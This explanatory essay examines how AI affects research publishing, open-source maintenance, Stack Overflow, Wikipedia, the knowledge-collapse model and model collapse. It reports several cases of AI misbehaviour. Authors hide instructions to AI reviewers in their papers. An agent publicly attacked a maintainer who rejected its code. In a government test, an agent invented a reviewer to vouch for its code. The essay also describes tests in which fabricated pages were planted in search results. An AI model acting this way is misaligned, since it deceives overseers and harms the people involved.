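Some low-quality papers contain only real data and real references. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes free data on hundreds of variables for thousands of people. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of papers that each link a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 190 between January and 9 October 2024.

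*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group can correlate the survey's variables with each other and look for statistically significant results without starting from a hypothesis. If the group tests 20 factors against 20 conditions, about 20 of the 400 pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were related, and each could become a paper. A reviewer of one such paper can reproduce its result but won't know about the other 399 tests. Statistical corrections for multiple tests work only if the authors report how many tests they ran.

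The growth in papers doesn't by itself show how much AI contributed. Suchak and colleagues attribute it partly to AI-assisted work and partly to paper mills, which mass-produce papers for sale and may well use AI themselves. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* notes a similar trend in studies that use public genetic data to infer the causes of disease.

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) relays reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers responded by refusing studies that rely on NHANES alone. Editors can apply this rule in minutes, so it shortens the queue of submissions, but it also turns away honest researchers who can't afford to collect more data.

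### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers also use chatbots. The detection company Pangram estimated that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were entirely AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which cites the estimate, notes that the estimate has not been peer reviewed. If a reviewer submits a chatbot's review without reading the paper, the conference records a chatbot's output as an expert's judgement. Authors can take advantage of this by putting instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on published papers that contain such instructions.

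Other conferences use AI openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. Participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews, not a substitute. In a study of over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Both uses may improve reviews, but neither reduces the number that people have to write.

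Conferences haven't settled on one rule for AI in peer review. ICLR permitted language models in 2026 and used them to screen papers before review. ICML applied two policies on reviewers' use of AI and compared them in a randomised experiment. In one survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

AI can also look for mistakes in papers that have already passed review. *To err is human* (Bianchi et al., 2025), which Zhao and colleagues cite, used a language model to count errors in published AI papers. An author who ran such a check before submitting could save reviewers time, but when the check is run on old papers, someone has to verify the possible errors it lists.

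### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Some mathematical submissions are much quicker to check when they include a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and many of the proofs include a Lean version. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service.

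Lean checks long proofs for gaps, which is the slowest part of a referee's work. A mathematician must still confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is new and worth knowing. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of main results have a Lean version.

Suppose a referee needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof and four hours to check one that Lean has verified (both times are invented). Checking 372 main results would take 14,880 hours without Lean. If 42% of them had Lean versions, it would take about 9,260 hours, almost all of it spent on the other 216. Machine-checking two-fifths of the results would therefore reduce the referees' time by only a little over a third.

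Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of an error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. It also quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which called the release "not a demonstration of science, but a demonstration of power."

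In OpenAI's defence, it found the errors itself, corrected them quickly and promised more Lean versions. Withholding the unchecked proofs would also have kept mathematicians from using the correct ones. But the company had shown earlier in the year that it could do more of the checking before publication. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

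### From false to genuine bug reports at curl

Software maintainers have received many more submissions, both bad and good. curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its maintainers used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws. During 2025, they received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026.

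curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had first tried gentler measures, according to the software news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI in their reports, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

The false reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report since March has involved AI to some degree and that most have been very good. About 15% to 16% identify a real vulnerability, the same share as before the AI flood, and many of the others identify ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but better AI tools probably matter too, because maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change.

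Better reports made the maintainers busier. According to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day by May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, mentions 18 in one day, as many as the project used to receive in two months. A false report needs no more work once a maintainer rejects it, but a real flaw requires someone to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning.

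Suppose each report takes an hour to judge and each real flaw takes ten more hours to deal with. A hundred reports then take 150 hours if 5 are real and 250 hours if 15 are. The maintainers deal with nearly twice as many real flaws per hour, but they have to work more hours, and the number of reports curl receives also doubled. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

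curl is safer for this work. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a single release that fixed 18 flaws, one of them introduced in 2001. A release planned for 14 October 2026 will fix 22 more, including one that curl rates as high severity, according to Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026).

In July, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They felt relieved almost at once and returned to reviewing proposed features, which security work had pushed aside. Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it, but said he would be surprised if they had. The pause was still a risk because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools, as he had warned in April.

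### The agent that wanted its code accepted

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom the MJ Rathbun account attacked in February 2026, was also dealing with a surge of AI-written submissions. He explains in a blog post about the attack that low-quality code had made it hard for the maintainers to keep up with reviews, so they had begun to require a human contributor who could show that they understood each change. He closed MJ Rathbun's proposal under that policy, and the agent complained in its post that the quality of the code wasn't the reason he rejected it.

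That complaint is partly fair, since a useful change is useful whoever writes it. But Willison (2026) points out in *12th February 2026* that the proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for small tasks that suit newcomers. A maintainer could often fix such a problem faster than they could teach a newcomer to do it, but the teaching is worth the time if the newcomer learns to contribute and perhaps later to review. If an agent takes the task, the project gets the fix but loses a chance to train one of the people it is short of.

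The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects. He claims he neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. If that's true, he spent no time on a post that a volunteer then had to answer in public.

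### When a submission is worth reviewing

Whether a submission helps depends more on how likely it is to be right, and how long that takes to check, than on whether the submitter used AI. Curl's worst and best reports both came from people using AI. If checking a report takes an hour and one in six reveals a vulnerability, maintainers spend six hours per vulnerability. If only one in fifty does, they spend fifty hours, and might find more vulnerabilities by searching the code themselves.

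Submitters can improve these odds by doing some of the checking. Someone who uses an agent to find a flaw can also have the agent write a short test that makes the program fail, then run the test before reporting the flaw. That may take the submitter ten minutes and save a maintainer an hour. A correct submission can still be unwelcome if it fixes something trivial while serious reports are waiting.

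Reviewers also need evidence they can check themselves. An agent can produce a confident explanation or a long list of references as easily as the submission itself, and in the UK government's test, one agent invented a reviewer to vouch for its code. A failing test or a Lean proof is more useful because the reviewer can run it without trusting the sender.

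## Can better AI advice reduce what a society knows?

Curl's maintainers and the referees of scientific papers have more submissions than they can read, but people have stopped contributing to some other shared resources. A programmer who gets a working fix from a chatbot has no need to ask the question in public, so the next programmer who searches for the same fault finds no answer. This can happen even when the advice is good, because better advice gives people less reason to ask elsewhere.

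### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers ask and answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 reduced posting there. Activity had already been falling for years, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. They therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, since ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were Mathematics and Math Overflow, since the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics.

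By the end of April 2023, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts, counting both questions and answers, than expected from the comparison sites. The average fall over the first six months was smaller, at 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10%, and the estimate was less certain. The true effect may be larger, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT.

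The share of posts that other users voted down stayed about the same, so ChatGPT did not simply replace the bad questions. Posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, compared with 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for people with more than 100. Experienced users cut back mostly on answers. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a sharp drop among new users, so researchers don't agree on who left first. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports a later study in which Kenny Ching tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

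Early on, the loss seemed to fall mainly on routine questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li analysed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. If that pattern had lasted, the site might have become smaller and more interesting, but in July 2026 it received only 1,442 new questions of any kind.

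PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the totals from the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (record year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In October 2026, CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026) counted 808 questions for the month up to its publication.

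Researchers can't attribute this whole collapse to AI as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did the first 25%, because no comparable sites remain unaffected by AI. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. The site also had a reputation for hostile moderation. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, of which 49% had been closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. But these older problems produced a much slower decline, of about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, the site would have received about a million questions in 2025, almost ten times as many as it did.

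Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the knowledge has not disappeared and that people now reach it in a different way. This is true of the archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which OpenAI gained access to under a 2024 agreement. But programming tools change, and without new questions the archive becomes increasingly out of date.

Programmers may also be solving the same problems in private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) warn in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that counting public posts doesn't show whether people have stopped producing knowledge or are now producing it in private. The difference matters less to the next programmer, who can't read a stranger's chat, than to AI companies, because a company that owns a chatbot can learn from its users' conversations while its competitors and the public can't.

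### Fewer readers on Wikipedia

The evidence that AI reduces contributions to Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 only the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and had it write its own version of each. They then compared articles that closely resembled GPT-3.5's versions with articles that didn't, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch.

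During their first six months, articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it disappeared for articles older than ten months. Editors are motivated by more than an audience, so they may respond to a loss of readers slowly or not at all.

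The well-imitated articles lost views only relative to the other articles, whose views rose while theirs hardly changed. ChatGPT may have kept away readers who would otherwise have come, or views of the two groups may have diverged for another reason. The similarity score is also an imperfect measure of what ChatGPT could tell people. Any article less than six months old in 2023 was written after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, though its subject may have been older.

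Wikipedia lost 8% of its human visits over a year, according to PPC Land, but its total visits rose because of increased traffic from crawlers, programs that copy pages for uses such as search engines and AI development. Crawlers use Wikipedia's servers as readers do, but they don't correct errors or donate, so Wikipedia now serves more requests with fewer potential editors. AI search answers probably account for some of the decline in human visits, but not necessarily all of it, since PPC Land doesn't break it down by cause.

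### A model of knowledge collapse

Two of the researchers on the Wikipedia study later helped build a mathematical model of where such declines could lead. The model appears in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It starts from the difference between general knowledge, which helps everyone, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor needs to understand how bonds work and also how much risk they can afford to take. A doctor needs to know about diseases in general and about the patient being treated.

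People often solve their own problems and produce knowledge that others can use through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault does so to repair their own system, and may then write up the cause on Stack Overflow. The repair alone justifies the engineer's time. The write-up mostly benefits strangers, so the engineer doesn't consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work. If an AI agent supplies the repair, the engineer doesn't investigate the fault and so has no explanation to post.

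The model turns this into three equations, using the symbols below. The right-hand column gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Effort each person puts into learning | People choose it |
| X | General knowledge the community has inherited | Depends on past effort |
| Y | How well a person knows their own situation | Depends on effort and AI |
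| τ | Accuracy of the AI's advice about that situation | 0, then 3 |
| I | Size of the group that pools its general knowledge | 20 |
| λ_G | General knowledge gained per unit of effort | 1 |
| λ_I | Personal knowledge gained per unit of effort | 10 |
| σ² | How much people's situations vary | 1 |
| Σ² | How much the world changes between periods | 0.1 |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 1.2 |

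X and Y are precisions: the higher the number, the smaller a person's likely error. General knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²

Each period, the community adds what everyone learned (λ_G·I·e) to what it already knew. Then the world changes, which makes some of that knowledge out of date. If Σ², which measures this change, were zero, knowledge could only grow. Because it is positive, a community that stops learning knows less and less about the current world.

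Each person's knowledge of their own situation comes from three sources, namely what they could guess beforehand, what they learn and what the AI tells them:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ

A person succeeds if their estimates of both the general facts and their own situation are close enough to the truth. The chance of being close enough at precision z is G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. G(1) is about 0.68 and G(4) about 0.95. In the simplest version of the model, a person's payoff is the chance of getting both right, minus the cost of effort:

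G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

The two chances multiply, so personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, an exact account of a patient's symptoms doesn't help a doctor who knows nothing about the disease.

In this basic version of the model, the AI only gives advice about the person's own situation and adds nothing to general knowledge. People know exactly how accurate it is, so they never trust it more than they should. Any harm the model predicts is therefore not caused by automation bias and would occur even among perfectly sensible users.

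### Why effort rises with general knowledge and falls with AI accuracy

A person keeps learning until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

G(X)·λ_I·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the gain and the right side is the cost. The function g is the slope of G, so it measures how much a small improvement in personal knowledge raises the chance of success.

More general knowledge increases the gain from learning about one's own situation, because G(X) multiplies that gain. Knowing one's own situation better helps more often when one also has the general facts right. More accurate AI decreases the gain, because G levels off. Someone who has already learned most of what they need to know about their case from AI gains little by finding out the rest.

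Knowledge and effort therefore support each other and can decline together. Whether a small stock of knowledge recovers or disappears depends on how strongly people respond when the reward for effort falls. Suppose X is close to zero and then halves. The effort needed to keep it from falling further is roughly proportional to X², so that effort drops to about a quarter. The reward for effort falls by a factor of about 1.4, because G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X when X is small.

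Economists measure the response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1). With an elasticity of 3, a 1.4-fold drop in the reward cuts effort by a factor of 2.8. That is less than fourfold, so people still do more than enough to maintain the remaining knowledge, and it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls by a factor of 5.7, which is more than fourfold, so knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, where α − 1 = 1/4, so a community's knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there only if α − 1 is below 1/4.

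### Ten periods with accurate AI

In the worked example, α is 1.2, so the elasticity is 5 and the trap exists. Without AI, each person's effort settles at about 0.152, and the community adds about 3 units of general knowledge each period (20 × 0.152). This raises X from 4.2 to about 7.2, and changes in the world then bring it back down to 4.2. People succeed about 85% of the time.

An AI with τ = 3 then becomes available.

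| Period | General knowledge (X) | Effort (e) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.2 | 0.152 | 0.85 |
| AI arrives | 4.2 | 0.0011 | 0.92 |
| 1 period later | 3.0 | 0.0009 | 0.87 |
| 2 periods later | 2.3 | 0.0007 | 0.83 |
| 4 periods later | 1.6 | 0.0004 | 0.76 |
| 10 periods later | 0.8 | 0.0002 | 0.61 |

The first users do better than anyone before them because they inherit general knowledge that earlier people worked for, and the AI tells them about their own situation. But effort has fallen by more than 99%, because the reward for it has dropped to about 37% of its earlier level and effort responds to the reward with an elasticity of 5. Two periods later, people succeed less often than they did without AI.

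The chance of success doesn't include the effort people save by using the AI. With that effort included, they are better off with the AI until about the fourth period. After that they are worse off by either measure, and the decline continues. After a hundred periods, they would succeed about 24% of the time, even though the AI's advice about their own situations would be as accurate as it was at the start.

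If one person gave up the AI after ten periods, they would have to work hard again and would succeed only about 54% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone else. One person's learning adds almost nothing to shared knowledge, so each person is better off continuing to use the AI.

The numbers are for an invented community. A period in the model has no set length, so the example can't show whether such a decline would take years or generations.

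### The best accuracy is not the highest

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, welfare in the model (the long-run payoff, including saved effort) rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. In the example, people with a less accurate AI, with τ = 1, succeed about 83% of the time, slightly less than without AI. But they do less than half as much work, so their payoff rises from about 0.76 to 0.79. Once τ exceeds about 2, no stable level of knowledge above zero remains, and knowledge collapses.

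They therefore propose that regulators could limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If knowledge has already fallen too far, regulators would first withhold the advice entirely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. A summary for general readers, MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls the withholding period a temporary moratorium and the best level a "sweet spot". It adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may also work.

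In the model, better pooling of what people learn, whether through public forums, open repositories or search engines, always helps, but the benefit grows slowly. If ten times as many people in the example shared their general knowledge, the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes unavoidable would rise only from about 2 to about 2.7. That would protect the community from an AI with τ = 2.5 but not from one with τ = 3.

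### How strongly do people respond?

The result depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured. If α in the example is 2 instead of 1.2, the elasticity is 1 and the same AI does no lasting damage to decisions. General knowledge falls from 5.2 to 3.9, people put in less than half as much effort, and their success rate ends up where it began, at about 93%. (Changing α also changes what a given amount of effort costs, which is why this community starts with more knowledge.)

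Kallel and El Louadi consider measuring this elasticity the top priority for future research. They expect it to vary between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while people who learn only to finish a task may stop as soon as a machine can finish it. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where years of compulsory training require a minimum amount of learning.

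The fall in posts on Stack Overflow can't show whether there is a trap. That depends on the elasticity, which compares the change in effort with the change in its reward, and nobody knows how much the reward for posting fell. A 25% drop in posts implies an elasticity of about 2.7 if the reward fell by 10%, which is too low for a trap, but about 5.6 if it fell by 5%, which is high enough for one.

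Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying organisations that introduce AI assistants at different times and tracking what their staff contribute to shared repositories and documentation. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since they expect the second group to matter more. Such a study would be useful, but it would measure how contributions respond to AI, whereas the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge a gap like this and offer only a speculative way to close it. A study lasting a few years could also miss slow changes in what a profession expects of its members.

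A low elasticity rules out the trap, but effort still falls as AI improves. With α = 2 and a far more accurate AI (τ = 10), people in the example would know almost everything about their own situations but succeed only about 61% of the time, because so few of them would be learning anything general. This seems odd, since an AI so good at individual cases would surely know something general too.

### AI as a source of general knowledge

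Kallel and El Louadi object that the model assumes AI only recycles general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 would also be counterexamples, to the extent that their proofs are correct. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning an engineer's private fix into clear documentation.

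The objection applies to the basic version of the model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse one in which machines add general knowledge, which they call synthetic data. They have in mind fields such as games and formal proof, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Because machines add to what people learn each period, knowledge can no longer fall to zero. But more accurate personal advice still reduces what people contribute, and it leaves the stock of general knowledge lower than less accurate advice would.

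How much this matters depends on how much the machines contribute. In the example, people added about 3 units of general knowledge a period before the AI arrived. If machines added 1 unit, X would settle at about 2.7 and people would succeed about 86% of the time, slightly more often than without AI, while making almost no effort. Replacing a third of the lost human contribution would be enough to prevent the harm, because the AI's personal advice makes up for the rest.

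That seriously challenges the pessimistic conclusion in fields where machines can check their own results, but less so in fields such as local history or patient care, where somebody has to visit an archive or examine a patient.

AI might also get more out of what people learn by pooling it better. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this only delays the loss unless pooling improves very fast. With the example's elasticity of 5, the effective size of the group would have to grow at least twelvefold for each one-unit rise in τ. With a lower elasticity, slower growth would be enough.

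The basic model may be too optimistic in one respect. It keeps the AI's accuracy fixed however little general knowledge remains, although the paper notes that AI models depend on human discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi add this dependence in their simplified version of the argument, and they treat a later decline in the quality of AI advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. The absence of such a decline would count more against their version than against the original equations, which don't require it.

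### People who learn for other reasons

Everyone in the model learns to solve their own problem. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out people whose main purpose is to maintain and pass on knowledge. She compares them to grandmothers, who in some accounts of human evolution used decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. A retired engineer who answers beginners' questions to pass on knowledge still has a reason to answer when an AI supplies fixes, because the engineer wasn't looking for one.

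Robbins shows that even a few such people would change the model's structure. If they keep adding knowledge when everyone else stops learning, their contribution has the same mathematical effect as synthetic data, and shared knowledge can no longer settle at zero. By the same arithmetic as before, a group that reliably added 1 unit a period would keep success in the example at about 86%.

Such people clearly exist. Wikipedia's patrollers and curl's maintainers do work that mostly benefits others. But AI may still affect them. On Stack Overflow, people with more than 100 earlier posts also posted less after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this is because answers bring their writers less recognition when the site has fewer visitors. People who enjoy teaching also have fewer chances to do it when fewer people ask questions.

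People can keep learning while the public benefits less from it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of about 30,900 technologists, 52% had learned a new coding skill or language that year, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Many programmers, then, still want to learn, which is evidence against the near-total withdrawal of effort in the worked example. But hardly anyone posted a question on the site that year. The model can't describe this case well because, in its equations, learning automatically produces something for the public.

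The experts Robbins has in mind spent decades solving problems themselves. If beginners hand those problems to agents and never learn to solve them, there may also be fewer such experts in thirty years, even if those who remain are generous.

### Who would accept less accurate advice?

Even if the model is right, the proposal to limit AI accuracy would be hard to carry out. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its product worse, and that a country acting alone would put its companies at a disadvantage. Accuracy is also difficult to define in law, since an AI system can be excellent at tax questions and poor at medical ones. They think rules for single professions are more realistic, because several professions already restrict how people may give advice.

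In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer expects governments to resist as well. He argues that the US, and to a lesser extent the UK, earn an unusually large share of their income from industries that sell tailored information, such as finance, marketing and advertising, so they would lose most from rules that favour shared knowledge over private advice. This is a conjecture that he doesn't test. He would prefer public institutions that reward people for verifying claims. Kallel and El Louadi also see more promise in pooling validated knowledge than in capping accuracy.

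The moratorium would be the hardest part to defend, because it would harm the people who lived through it. Suppose regulators in the example switched off the AI after ten periods. The chance of success would immediately drop from 61% to about 54%, and everyone would have to work much harder. A patient misdiagnosed that year would not benefit from the knowledge available to later patients. The chance of success would rise to about 76% in the next period and about 83% in the one after.

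Recovery is this quick only because people in the model can resume learning at full speed as soon as the AI disappears. A profession would take much longer to rebuild its knowledge if its experienced members had retired without training successors, and its clients would still remember how good the AI's advice had been.

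## Do errors grow when AI systems learn from AI-written text?

As people post fewer answers and articles, more of the text that AI systems read comes from other AI systems. Mistakes can pass from one system to the next through two loops. In the training loop, a developer trains a new model partly on text that older models wrote. In the retrieval loop, which involves no retraining, an agent finds a page and uses it in an answer, someone publishes the answer, and another agent finds it.

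The retrieval loop can run much faster, because a search engine can return a page soon after it appears. In the stone bridge case, the false sentence passed through this loop when an agent cited the newspaper's anniversary piece in the encyclopaedia. Even if a developer chooses training text very carefully, the model could repeat a false claim from a page it finds the day after its release.

### How a rare fact disappears

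Suppose 99 pages say that the flood destroyed the bridge and one says that the council closed it for repairs. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new pages, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the repairs. The chance that none of them mentions the repairs is about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those pages, it will never mention the repairs, and neither will any model trained on its output. If one or two pages do mention the repairs, the fact survives that round but can still disappear later. After ten rounds, the chance that it is gone is over 80%.

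Each model in this example perfectly copies the proportions it was given, so the fact disappears through chance alone. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a process must end with only one account left. Each account's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the account of the repairs has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of entirely replacing the account of the collapse.

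Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Models first lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is usually much less varied. Real models also add errors of their own, because they can't represent everything they read and their training doesn't find the best possible fit.

To test this, the researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a replacement for the whole collection. They trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. So the models lost variety while accumulating new errors. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

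### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new AI text is usually added to existing human text rather than replacing it. When they let both accumulate, their models didn't collapse. In the bridge example, a developer who kept the 100 original pages and added 100 new ones each round would have 1,100 pages after ten rounds. Even if no model had mentioned the repairs again, one of the original pages still would, so later models could learn about them, though they might rarely mention them.

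The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some original text prevented most of the damage. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. A small decline counts as collapse if the term means any loss compared with human data, but not if it means errors that grow without limit.

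More recent work has tested AI text that developers add to training data on purpose. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models. Some of the AI text was rephrased web pages, and some was textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than web text alone. Models trained only on the textbook chapters did notably worse than those trained on web text.

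The difference may arise because a rephrased page still contains what a person wrote, while a textbook chapter depends on what the model already knows. But the ordinary web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from tidying messy pages, and a company that already cleans its data might gain less. Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they got facts right.

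Even so, the results count against the strongest warnings. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which collapse could occur when as little as 1% of the training data was synthetic, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives a figure of 0.1% from the same line of research. If either figure held for all AI text, a mixture that was one-third rephrased pages should have failed badly.

A good average score can hide a decline in weaker skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared a Llama model with a version trained further on accumulated AI-written examples, using school mathematics problems. The extra training tended to strengthen skills the model was already good at and weaken those it was bad at.

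Kang and colleagues knew which of their text was synthetic, but a developer who collects web pages has to work it out. *Context Collapse* lists filtering text by provenance (where it came from) as one remedy. Detectors miss some AI text, but filtering may still be good enough if plenty of human text remains. Developers can also keep using pages from before ChatGPT. Those pages can't cover anything that has happened since, so recent events that few people wrote about are probably most at risk.

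### Search results full of AI-written pages

Filtering the training data doesn't affect what a model finds when it searches. Yu, Kim and Kim tested the retrieval loop at NAVER, a South Korean search company, in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026). For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages through Google and had a small GPT-5 model write 20 more by combining and rewriting some of those ten. They added the AI-written pages one at a time, then had a ranking program pick the top ten results and a model answer the question from them. The table gives the results for BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words.

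| AI-written share of all pages | AI-written share of top ten | AI-written share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% |

The AI-written pages replaced most of the original pages in the results but didn't make the answers worse. The AI-written pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), perhaps because each combined several pages. Someone who tracked only the accuracy of the answers wouldn't have noticed the change in sources.

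The experiment can't show whether errors build up over several rounds of rewriting, though, because every AI-written page drew directly on the original ten pages rather than on another AI-written page.

Yu and colleagues also added pages in which a model had deliberately replaced facts with plausible falsehoods. When BM25 ranked the pages, the false ones made up as much as 24% of the top ten, but the answering model cited almost none of them, and accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. When a language model ranked the pages, almost none of the false ones reached the top ten. However, the false pages were written without using the originals, and copying a good page and changing one date might be more effective.

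### When a model retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith of Graphite, the agency that also counted AI-written articles on the web, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. They had the model answer a question ten times from a set of web pages, then expand one answer into an article. They added the article to the set, searched the set again and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. In other versions, they replaced the original pages one by one or all at once.

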